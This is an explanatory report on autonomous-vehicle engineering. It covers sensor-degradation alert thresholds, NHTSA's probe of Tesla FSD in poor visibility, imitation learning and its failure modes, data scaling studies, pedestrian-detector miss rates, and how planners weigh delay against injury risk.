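Suppose the software calculates one degradation score a second. In clear weather the scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. When the car enters a fog bank, the average rises by 1 every second, and after six seconds the car can no longer stop in time for an obstacle ahead. If the readings vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the choice of threshold has these effects:

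| Alert threshold | False alarms in clear weather | Average warning before the car can no longer stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | About 5 an hour | 3 seconds |
| 4 | One every 9 hours | 2 seconds |
| 5 | One every 970 hours | 1 second |

Each increase in the threshold makes false alarms much rarer but shortens the warning by one second, in which a car at 65 mph travels 29 metres. A driver who gets five false alarms an hour will probably start ignoring them. At the highest threshold, a driver who has glanced away may not have time to look up and brake.

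A better signal, perhaps from another type of sensor, can reduce both errors. Otherwise designers must decide how bad each one is. If *C_f* is the cost of responding needlessly and *C_m* the cost of failing to respond, the car should respond when the probability of impairment exceeds

C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If missing an impairment is 1,000 times as bad as slowing down needlessly, the car should slow down once the probability of impairment reaches about 0.1%. Stopping needlessly on a freeway might be 100 times as bad as slowing down needlessly, which would raise the threshold for stopping to about 9%. A car can therefore reasonably require much stronger evidence to stop than to slow down.

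Carmakers also face pressure to reduce false alarms, because drivers complain when a car brakes for no obvious reason. In May 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, wrote to Tesla about 758 reports of unexpected braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years (NHTSA, 2022). The reports do not show that poor visibility or the move to cameras caused the braking.

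### Why a hidden road can look empty

An object detector lists the objects it finds. If the list is empty, a simple planner treats the road as clear, even if the camera recorded only grey fog. A network trained mostly on clear-weather images can assign a high probability that a foggy patch is empty, because smooth patches without edges in those images were nearly always open road or sky. The network has no separate output to indicate that the camera could not have recorded an object there, unless its designers add one.

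Suppose one stretch of road in 1,000 has a stopped vehicle on it, and a detector finds 99% of such vehicles in clear weather. When it reports nothing, the chance that a vehicle is there is about 1 in 100,000. In fog the same detector might find only 20% of them, and the chance would then be about 1 in 1,250. A planner that used the clear-weather figure in fog would underestimate the risk by a factor of 80.

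Comparing the outputs of several networks may not expose the error. If they were all trained on similar clear-weather recordings, they may all classify the road as empty, and their outputs will differ little.

A safer design requires evidence that a space is free. A lidar echo from the road surface 80 metres ahead shows that nothing blocked the beam, but if no echo returns, the path may or may not be clear. A camera provides weaker evidence of free space when it detects lane markings or the texture of the asphalt. The perception system can then label each space as free, occupied or unobserved, and the planner can keep the car slow enough to stop before it enters unobserved space.

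### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

When Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, it developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. NHTSA is now investigating whether that system detects poor visibility and warns drivers in time.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, under an order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automation, and started work on an update to the detection system the next day. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. In its first request for information, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), the agency asked broadly how well FSD could perform in poor visibility.

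When NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. The investigation covers 3,203,754 cars, with model years going back to 2016, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) noted that the upgrade could give the agency a basis for seeking a recall.

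NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, had given no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and NHTSA found that in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla concluded that the update begun in June 2024 might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. Tesla had also announced a "direct photon-counting" feature in April 2025, which it said eliminated the effect of glare. If this means giving the network the sensor's raw readings, it could preserve faint differences that ordinary image processing discards, but it could not recover detail from pixels already at their maximum.

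On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several concern the trade-off between false alarms and late warnings. NHTSA asked for:

- the thresholds in two versions of the detection software, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, with counts of their correct and incorrect results;
- the number of training examples with fog, glare and airborne dust;
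- the time from when an obscured area first comes into view to when the system recognises it, and from there to an alert;
- any changes since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they caused more missed detections.

NHTSA also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Fewer chimes would annoy drivers less, but a driver looking away from the screen could miss a silent alert. Another request lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including a post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions." NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

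In its fourth request, NHTSA asks for the tests, data and internal messages behind "Radar Saves Us," an internal document that Tesla gave the agency during the preliminary evaluation, because it considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only detection. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document "almost certainly" contains an analysis showing that radar detects what cameras miss, but acknowledges that its contents are unknown. NHTSA's description is better evidence of those contents than the title is, but it does not reveal what Tesla concluded.

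Tesla had until 12 August to reply. On 5 August it asked for six more weeks to answer eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us," the details of each crash and the changes to reduce false braking. The next day NHTSA moved the deadline for those answers to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). By early December 2026 no answers from Tesla had become public, and NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

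The agency has therefore raised serious concerns but has not yet concluded that the cars have a safety defect. The public figures are also not enough to calculate a crash rate. The count of nine crashes may be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. No one has published how far the cars drove on FSD in fog, glare or dust. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but that would not separate good visibility from bad. Without the mileage driven in poor visibility, nobody can tell from the crashes whether FSD does better or worse than human drivers in the same conditions.

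It is also unknown whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. Radar could plausibly have helped where FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead, since glare does not affect it and fog and dust barely do. But a low-resolution radar can confuse a stopped vehicle with metal beside the road, and the software would still have had to act on the radar reading when the cameras showed nothing. To find out, investigators would need to reconstruct each crash with a specific radar and software for combining its readings with the cameras'. They could find that warnings came too late without these reconstructions, because Tesla could be at fault for the warnings whatever sensors it had chosen.

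### With and without a driver

A supervised car can hand control to the driver when its cameras fail. The driver can lower a visor, move their head to see past the glare, or decide that the fog is too thick for the current speed. But in dense fog the driver may see little better than the cameras. The driver also needs enough warning to understand the problem and act. If the alert comes just before impact, the driver has almost no chance of preventing the crash but is still legally responsible for it.

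A driverless car with impaired sensors must itself reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop in as safe a place as it can find. From 65 mph, braking gently at 2 metres per second squared takes about 14 seconds and 210 metres. Changing lanes to reach the shoulder may take longer, and the car must still detect other traffic throughout. It therefore has to respond while it has some useful sensing left, so it needs a lower threshold for responding or a second type of sensor that the same weather does not impair. A remote worker can offer only limited help, since they see video from the same obscured cameras.

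An operator can also keep its cars out of conditions they cannot handle, as Tesla does by ending its Austin taxi service at 11 pm. But forecasts can miss a dust cloud or a patch of fog, so the car still needs to detect them.

EA26002 covers only FSD Beta and FSD (Supervised). However, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), Tesla was developing its driverless system from the supervised one. If the driverless version has kept a weakness in detecting impaired sensors, a late alert will be of no use in a Cybercab, because the passenger has no controls to take over.

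## What a system learns from recorded driving

A network that classifies fog as empty road usually does so because its training images contained little fog. The rest of its behavior depends on its training recordings in the same way. Most driving networks start with imitation learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network until its output resembles what human drivers did. Nobody has to define good driving, but the network can learn only from what those drivers did, what the sensors recorded and what the developers kept.

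### From driving log to training example

A driving log holds a car's sensor readings, its movements and, if a person was at the wheel, that person's actions. Developers first decide whose driving to copy. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo used only recordings of the company's safety drivers and left out every mile that the software had driven (*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, 2025). They sampled nearly 6 million drives, cut 30-second segments from them, and filtered out invalid, dull or duplicate material. That left 59.8 million segments, or 447,000 hours. They slid a 16-second window along each segment in steps of 1.5 seconds. The first 5 seconds of a window are the model's input, and the other 11 are the future it must predict. Each segment yields about nine examples, for a total of 541 million.

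The choice of which recordings to train on matters because ordinary driving is repetitive. Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA kept roughly the natural mix of maneuvers in the 8,192 hours of driving, from more than ten countries, that they used in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). Lane keeping made up 91.8% of it, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%.

The driver's path serves as the label for imitation, so it needs no extra work, but other labels do. NVIDIA's software used map data to work out when a car was turning or changing lanes, and the researchers inspected odd cases by hand. Training a perception system usually requires people to draw boxes around objects. The public dataset nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, labelled twice a second, with more than 1.4 million boxes in 23 categories, according to *EgoFSD* (2024). That is about 35 boxes for every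 labelled moment.

A detector can only label objects using its list of categories. Suppose the list has no entry for a horse-drawn carriage. A typical classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the listed types and "background", so the carriage must get one of those labels. If it is labeled "truck", the prediction system will predict that it accelerates like a truck. A simple planner will treat the road as clear if the label is "background".

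One remedy is to predict which parts of space are occupied, regardless of what occupies them. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study involving the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, describes a model that predicts occupied space and its movement over the next three seconds. The model also has a separate detector for small stationary objects, which occupancy prediction tends to miss.

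### The imitation loss

Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the recording. Waymo's study divides each movement into small steps from a fixed list, much as a language model divides text into words. The loss for one road user is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(aₜ | a₍<ₜ₎, S)

Here *S* is the scene, *aₜ* is the movement recorded at step *t*, *a₍<ₜ₎* are the earlier movements, and *θ* are the network's parameters. A step adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gave the recorded movement a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01. Waymo's version sums the loss over eight road users, so the model also learns to predict the traffic around the car.

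Other models output a path directly, and training minimises its distance from the human's path. This can fail when drivers act differently in the same situation. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the path with the lowest average squared error runs straight into the obstacle. A model that outputs probabilities can keep both options. The NVIDIA model outputs only one path, so the researchers give it the next manoeuvre. This determines whether it turns or goes straight, but not which side of an obstacle it passes.

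Neither loss measures the consequences of an error. A plan 30 centimetres to the left of the human's path gets the same penalty whether the space on the left is empty or holds a cyclist. The losses also leave out traffic law unless developers add it. Zheng and colleagues attribute their model's inconsistent scores on obeying traffic rules partly to having to infer the rules from examples of people driving.

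### Compounding error

A driving model's errors affect the input it receives next, which is not the case in most machine learning. If the model steers slightly too far right, the next camera image is taken from too near the kerb, a position that good drivers rarely get into. The recorded driving therefore contains few examples of what to do there, and the model is more likely to make another error.

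Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate before improving on it. Let *ε* be the probability that the model differs from the expert at any one step, measured on the expert's own driving. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and *J* is the expected total cost over *T* steps. Then

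J(model) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

If *ε* = 0.0001 and *T* = 1,000, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, the model has about a 10% chance of making at least one error during the drive. If it never recovers, an error will spoil about 500 steps on average, so the expected number of spoiled steps per drive is about 50. The bound is 100 because it allows for somewhat worse cases. A model that agrees with the expert 99.99% of the time could therefore still spend several per cent of its time driving badly.

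Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a model on the expert's driving.
2. Let the model drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

The training data now includes the model's own mistakes, so the extra cost can grow in proportion to *εT*. With the same numbers, the bound is 0.1, a thousandth of the earlier one.

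That figure is for the favourable case. The full bound is *uTε* plus a constant, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. *u* is small on an empty road, where the expert soon recovers, but beside a truck it may be too late to recover. In the worst case, *u* grows with *T* and the advantage disappears. The new *ε* is also measured in situations that the model's own driving led to, which are probably harder than the expert's. Even so, an error rate ten times higher would raise the bound only to 1.

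Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, where a crash is harmless. On a public road, letting a partly trained system drive is dangerous, and people find it hard to say how far they would have turned the wheel when they are not driving. Simulators avoid the danger but are less realistic. A driver who takes over from a supervised system also supplies something close to the corrections DAgger needs, because the demonstration starts where the software went wrong, but these takeovers cover only the errors that the driver noticed.

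Designers can also make small errors less likely to build up. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that having the model choose movements from a fixed list helps, because it limits the precision available to the model, though they did not test this effect separately.

### Braking because the car is already braking

A model can match the recordings closely and still learn the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes the classic example, in which the training images show both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light predicts braking at the next moment very well, the model learns to brake when the light is on. But a hazard caused both the braking and the light, and the model may not brake for the hazard when it drives on its own.

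de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, showed that giving a model more information could make it perform worse for this reason. They found the effect in standard control tasks and in realistic driving. Their solution was to find out which inputs really mattered, by letting the model act or by asking the expert.

The dashboard light is easy to crop out of the picture, but a car's own recent movement gives a similar clue that is harder to remove. If a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the log records ten decisions a second, a model that repeats the previous action will be right 299 times out of 300. Its only error is failing to set off when the light turns green, so a car that drove this way would stay stopped.

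Researchers call this the inertia problem, and they call the more general tendency of a model to repeat its last action the copycat problem. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) criticised the 2019 method because the number of possible causal structures it has to consider grows exponentially, and because it relied on simplified tests with a misleading signal added on purpose. The 2020 paper's own method targeted only the previous action and needed no driving during training. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) addressed the inertia problem in self-driving cars.

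*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) concludes that each version of the problem has needed its own fix, and that no fix has been shown to transfer to another version. The exception is DAgger, which is general but resource-intensive. The paper also mentions a dissenting view that the real cause is feedback from the model's own actions, which bring it into unfamiliar situations. The two explanations overlap in practice, since a model that copies its last action goes wrong only once its actions affect the situations it faces next.

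Other cars can provide misleading clues too. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, trained models on recorded traffic, then randomly removed some surrounding vehicles from the simulation. The models drove worse, although having fewer vehicles around should have made driving easier. They had apparently learned to rely partly on vehicles that had no bearing on what the car should do.

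### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

In an open-loop test, a model plans from a recorded scene, and the plan is scored by how far it is from what the human driver did. The next scene starts from the human's position, whatever the model planned. The test is quick and uses real sensor data, but errors cannot compound, and a model that copies the car's current motion can score very well.

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) presented a small network that used only the car's own past path, speed and similar readings, with no camera or lidar input. Its average error on nuScenes was about 20% lower than that of models with full perception.

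The past path in that test came from a human driver, so it might have revealed part of the answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed it in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, where their network, Ego-MLP, received only the current speed, acceleration, yaw angle and a command such as "turn left". They compared it with UniAD and VAD, two well-known camera-based end-to-end models, and with a rule that keeps the car going straight at its current speed. Each figure is an average over plans of one, two and three seconds.

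| Planner | Distance from the human's path | Plans that hit a road user | Plans that cross the road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and car's motion | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, cameras and car's motion | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
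| VAD, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD, car's motion and blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |

A network with no view of the road did slightly better than the best model with cameras when scored by distance from the human driver's path, the usual measure. Even driving straight ahead gave a smaller error than both models when they had no information about the car's motion. Replacing VAD's images with blank ones reduced its object detection score to zero but added only 9 centimetres to its average error. Halving the speed reading while leaving the images unchanged raised the error to 3.19 metres.

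Much of this is due to the test data. The car is driving straight in 73.9% of nuScenes, so holding the current speed and direction is usually close to what the human did. On the measure in the last column, which Li and colleagues introduced, Ego-MLP does worse than UniAD and VAD. The measure also revealed a flaw in a step UniAD uses to steer its plans away from other road users. The step cut collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83%.

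Averages can also hide an improvement in difficult driving. When the researchers also trained their own simple camera model to detect the road layout, its overall collision rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%, even though its rate in turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. There were too few turns to affect the average much.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) defends open-loop tests by attributing their flaws to the test data and metrics. This is partly right, since more turns in the data and a penalty for leaving the road would have exposed Ego-MLP's weaknesses sooner. But an open-loop test cannot measure whether a car can recover from its own mistakes, whichever scenes it includes.

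In a closed-loop test, unlike an open-loop one, the car's plan changes what happens next. But simulated images differ from real ones, and simulated drivers may not react as people would. Developers therefore have good reason to use open-loop tests to discard bad models quickly and closed-loop tests to choose among the rest.

### How performance grows with data

Waymo's study asked what a developer gains from a larger training run. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, at seven levels of computing. The models worked from lists of road users, road lines and traffic lights rather than from camera images. At each level the researchers found the best balance between the size of the model and the number of examples. With *C* as the amount of computing, *N* the best number of parameters and *D* the best number of examples, they found

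N ∝ C^0.63,  D ∝ C^0.44

with uncertainties of 0.08 and 0.06. With ten times the computing, then, a developer should make the model about 4.3 times as large and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing. For its size, a driving model therefore needs far more data, but it is also easier to run in a car.

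The loss fell along a curve of the form

L(C) = aC^b + L_∞

where *b* is negative and *L_∞* is a floor that more computing does not remove. Some floor is inevitable because nobody can predict exactly what every driver will do. Baniodeh and colleagues think theirs may also come from the limited dataset, the overlap between examples and the sparse description of each scene.

They then tested the models in closed loop, in simulated scenarios of 30 seconds. Failures fell as computing grew, along a similar curve. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence about safety because of how failure was defined. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much more or much less of the route than the human had. A car that waited prudently for longer than the human could therefore fail. The failure count partly measures resemblance to human driving, as the training loss does, so the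 two could be expected to improve together. The count does not show how fast collisions alone fell. The researchers say that their range of computing is too narrow to establish a law for closed-loop results.

Li Auto's study looked at data more directly, with training sets from 10,000 to 4 million demonstrations, the largest holding about 30,000 hours. In the open-loop test, the error *Y* fell with the number of demonstrations *X* as

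Y = 0.6833 X^−0.188

Doubling the data cuts the error by about 12%, and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data. Zheng and colleagues did not find this relationship in closed loop. Scores for efficiency and route following rose steadily with more data, while safety and comfort improved quickly at first, then slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The closed-loop test used only 100 reconstructed scenes and did not match the open-loop test, so some of the difference in results may come from the tests themselves.

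The kind of data mattered as much as the amount. The researchers added examples of two side-road scenarios that the model handled badly, while keeping the total amount of data constant. Doubling the examples cut the error in those scenarios by 9.7% to 16.9%, and quadrupling them cut it by 22.8% to 32.9%. So adding a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen recordings reduced the error in a problem scenario about as much as doubling the whole dataset reduced the average error.

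NVIDIA's study found more benefit from adding data. Naumann and colleagues trained on sets from 16 to 8,192 hours, and *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) describes the gains as roughly log-linear in both kinds of test, meaning that each doubling of the data brought a similar improvement. Naumann and colleagues left the car's past path out of the inputs because it can reveal where the car will go next. This may have made their open-loop scores more informative than most, although the model still received the current speed and acceleration.

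Jeon and colleagues' imitation model levelled off much sooner, after about 20,000 scenes of nine seconds, or 50 hours. The model was simpler and trained on scenes without traffic lights, so this number may not apply to a commercial system. To explain the failures that remained with more data, the researchers trained simple classifiers to extract the model's predictions of where nearby vehicles would go from its internal numbers. Models trained on more data were better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions, information about the critical vehicle still appeared too late. When the researchers corrected the mistaken predictions inside the network, its plans shifted towards safer paths, so the late predictions probably contributed to the unsafe plans.

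Taken together, the studies support collecting more data, but they give little reason to expect that volume alone will produce safe driving. Most of each new hour repeats what the model can already do. (Events that no recording contains are a separate problem.)

### New places and night driving

Naumann and colleagues put training and test drives in separate areas, mostly in Europe and North America, so that their model could not score well by memorising roads. This tests how well the model handles new streets, but does not isolate the effect of crossing a border. In Britain, a model trained only in France would encounter roundabouts that run the other way, different signs and different habits at pedestrian crossings. To measure the effect of a border, researchers would have to leave a whole country out of the training data, test the model there, and compare its results with those of a model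 whose training included that country.

Recordings of other people's driving may be a cheaper way to learn local habits than demonstrations by safety drivers, because a car with sensors records everyone around it. Baniodeh and colleagues left the Waymo car's own path out of the training data and tested whether their models could predict it. Ten miles of watching other road users helped as much as two to three miles of demonstrations by a safety driver. All the recordings came from Waymo's own cars in places they already drove, so matching a safety driver's demonstrations may take more observation elsewhere.

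Night driving is also scarce in the logs. It made up 9% of NVIDIA's data, or about 740 hours of the largest set and less than an hour and a half of the smallest. Snow and ice made up 5%. A model may drive badly at night because the images are dark, because it was trained on too few examples, or both. Recording more night driving can fix only the lack of examples.

### Which pedestrians the detectors miss

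Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, tested eight pedestrian detectors used in research on 8,311 street images. They labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children, leaving out people who were very small in the image or largely hidden. The first version of the study reported that the detectors missed, on average, 46.57% of children and 26.91% of adults, and that their miss rate was 7.52 percentage points higher for dark-skinned pedestrians than for light-skinned ones. King's College London publicised both gaps in *driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* and attributed the second to training images that contained too few people with dark skin.

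*Bias Behind the Wheel*, the retitled current version of the paper, still reports that the detectors miss more children than adults (43.89% versus 23.75%). It no longer reports a statistically significant gap by skin tone; the difference is 0.44 points. There was already reason to doubt the original skin-tone result, because two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, had gaps of about 30 points while the other six averaged about 0.2. The sample was also smaller, with 789 dark-skinned and 2,724 light-skinned pedestrians.

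Children are harder to detect partly because they are smaller and cover fewer pixels. Adding more images of children to the training data therefore might not close the gap, although sharper cameras might narrow it. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested whether such gaps persist among pedestrians who appear the same size in the image, and also compared different poses and partly hidden bodies.

Darkness made detection worse for every group. In the first version of the study, the miss rate rose from 43.75% by day to 68.49% at night for children, and from 21.70% to 41.86% for adults. The detectors missed men and women about equally often by day, but at night they missed 40.05% of women and 36.55% of men. The night figure for children is rough because the main set of night images contains only 68 children.

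These results do not measure the risk of being hit by a driverless taxi. The detectors are research models that process single camera images, whereas a car records many images of a person as it approaches, and lidar does not depend on skin tone or street lighting. But the gap in miss rates between children and adults is large and appeared in all eight detectors, which is reason enough for developers to publish their own miss rates for children.

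### What copying people passes on

Much of what a model copies from people is useful. Waymo's recordings include drivers negotiating with pedestrians and cyclists over who goes first, finding a way through roadworks and making room for emergency vehicles. Writing rules for all of these situations would be hard. A model trained on the recordings may also behave as other road users expect, which makes the car easier to share a road with.

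The system also learns bad habits from the recordings. If most recorded drivers on a stretch of road exceed the limit by 5 mph, the plan with the lowest loss exceeds it too. Developers can remove the worst examples or record only trained drivers, as Waymo did in its study. But if nearly everyone speeds on that road, strict filtering will leave little data from it.

Some driving habits are harder to notice in a log. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites American studies which found that drivers were less likely to yield to Black pedestrians, who therefore waited 32% longer to cross. No single recording would reveal this pattern, since a driver who fails to stop may just be in a hurry.

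Yoldas and colleagues tested whether general-purpose AI models have similar biases. They had one such model describe street images of a pedestrian about to cross, checked and edited the descriptions by hand, and kept 3,157 of them. They then varied only the pedestrian's personal details. Qwen-3, a small language model, chose to stop for 61% of pedestrians described as female, compared with 92% when the text gave no gender. For those described as paralysed, it stopped 10% of the time. Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o stopped almost every time, with differences of a few percentage points at most. The researchers also tested models that process images, whose median stopping rates ranged from 1% to 30% even in scenes where they had answered that the car needed to stop for the pedestrian to cross safely.

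These models are mostly small and all well behind current ones, and none was trained on driving logs. Their biases presumably came from internet text and images, and do not closely match those of human drivers. The experiment is a reason to test a general-purpose model before letting it decide when a car yields, but the results do not show that imitation learning passes on drivers' racial bias.

A planner's inputs limit which differences between pedestrians it can learn to respond to. The model in Waymo's scaling study receives each road user's position, speed, heading and dimensions, so it could learn to treat short pedestrians differently from tall ones, but it has no information about skin colour. An end-to-end model that works from camera images does have that information, and if drivers in its recordings yielded less often to some people, copying that behaviour accurately would lower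 its loss.

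## How a planner weighs speed against the risk of injury

Copying recorded drivers gives a planner no measure of how bad a collision would be. Designers can supply one by putting harm into a cost function, next to delay, discomfort and broken traffic rules. For a candidate trajectory *u*, a simple version is

J(u) = w_d D(u) + w_c C(u) + w_v V(u) + w_h Σᵢ pᵢ(u) Hᵢ(u)

*D* is the delay in seconds, *C* scores discomforts such as hard braking, and *V* scores rule violations. The last term is the expected harm. For each road user *i*, it multiplies the probability of a collision, *pᵢ*, by the severity of the likely injury, *Hᵢ*. Each weight *w* sets how much its term counts.

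Only the ratios between the weights matter, since doubling all of them does not change how the trajectories rank. If *H* counts serious injuries, the ratio w_h / w_d is the maximum number of seconds of delay that the planner will add to prevent one serious injury. A network trained purely by imitation has no explicit ratio, but the speed at which it passes parked cars implies one.

### Weights, hard limits and ranked rules

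When a planner compares options by adding up weighted terms, a large enough gain on one term can outweigh a loss on any other. Suppose it adds 10 penalty points for crossing a solid line and one for each second of delay. A car stuck behind a broken-down van will cross the line once the predicted time saved exceeds 10 seconds. That may be sensible for a painted line, but the same arithmetic would let a long enough delay justify running a red light.

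A hard limit removes any trajectory that breaks it before the planner scores the rest. But sometimes every available trajectory breaks some limit, and the car still has to do something. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that sorts trajectories into four levels of validity and always chooses from the highest level available. The planner can exceed a set "maximum acceptable risk" only when it has no better option, and it then ignores comfort and progress and minimises risk alone.

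Designers can also rank the rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used. Each rule in a rulebook is a function that scores how badly a trajectory violates it. If the rules have a complete ranking, the planner compares two trajectories on the highest-ranked rule where their scores differ. In one example, a car is going too fast to stop for an obstacle but could cross a double line into an empty lane. It crosses because avoiding collisions ranks above obeying the line. Under such a ranking, saving time could never justify a collision.

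The way a speeding violation is scored can change which of two drives ranks as worse. For a limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess speed. Driving at 50 km/h for ten seconds is worse than driving at 60 km/h for four seconds on the first measure (10 against 4), but better on the second (50 against 60).

A rulebook can leave some rules unranked so a country or developer can rank them later. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) also allows several rules to share a rank, and compares trajectories by their worst violation among those rules.

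Censi and colleagues also treat a collision that would be the car's fault as worse than one that someone else causes, which is harder to accept. Under this ranking, a car that cannot stop in time hits the obstacle in its own lane instead of swerving into an oncoming vehicle. That seems right in this case, but strictly ranking fault above injury would also make the car choose a severe crash that was someone else's fault over a minor one that was its own.

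Strict ranking also works badly for small risks. If expected harm ranks above delay, any reduction in harm justifies any delay, so the car should creep past every parked vehicle or not set off at all. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. To avoid it, designers must let the planner ignore risks below some tolerance. Choosing that tolerance again means deciding how much risk of injury to accept to save time.

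### How impact speed affects injury

An injury-risk curve gives the probability of an injury of a certain severity at each impact speed. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, fitted such curves for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They used 202 crashes from 2015 to 2022 in which the front of a car, SUV or pickup hit a pedestrian. For a pedestrian of average age and a vehicle of average height, the probability of a serious or fatal injury at an impact speed of *s* km/h is

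P = 1 / (1 + e^(0.460 − 0.091(s − 42.8)))

Serious injuries here include broken bones that protrude through the skin, while simple fractures and concussions count as moderate. Most of the percentages below come from IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), and the rest are calculated from the study's formulas.

| Impact speed | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or worse | Death |
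|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 30% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 20 mph | 46% | 18% | 1% |
| 25 mph | 62% | 32% | 3% |
| 30 mph | 76% | 50% | 7% |
| 35 mph | 86% | 67% | 19% |

The height of a vehicle's front end also affects the risk of injury. A pedestrian hit at 27 mph has a 30% chance of serious injury if the vehicle is a car of median height, and a 62% chance if it is a median pickup, whose front end is 13 inches higher. Pedestrians in the United States suffer serious injuries at lower speeds than those in a comparable German study, and Monfort and Mueller attribute most of the difference to taller vehicles. If the planner for an American SUV used the German study's injury risk curve, it would therefore underestimate the harm.

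The two crash databases contain too many severe cases, so the researchers reweighted the data to match national figures. They also left out everyone under 16, because a bonnet hits a shorter person higher on the body, so the curves do not directly cover children. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* gives some reason to expect worse outcomes for them. When a 133-kilogram service robot hit a child dummy's head at 6.9 mph, the measured forces implied a 14% chance of serious head injury. The adult formula gives about 3% at that speed. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the test used a robot rather than a car and aimed at the head.

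### An illustrative example: a child behind a parked car

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A car is about to pass a line of parked vehicles, and a child may step out 10 metres ahead of it. The brakes act after 0.3 seconds and slow the car by 7 metres per second squared. At 17 mph the car stops in about 6.4 metres, well short of the child. At 25 mph it travels 3.4 metres before it starts to slow. Its speed on reaching the child is

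v_hit = √(v² − 2a(x − vt))

where *x* is the 10 metres available, *v* the initial speed, *t* the delay and *a* the deceleration. The result is about 13 mph.

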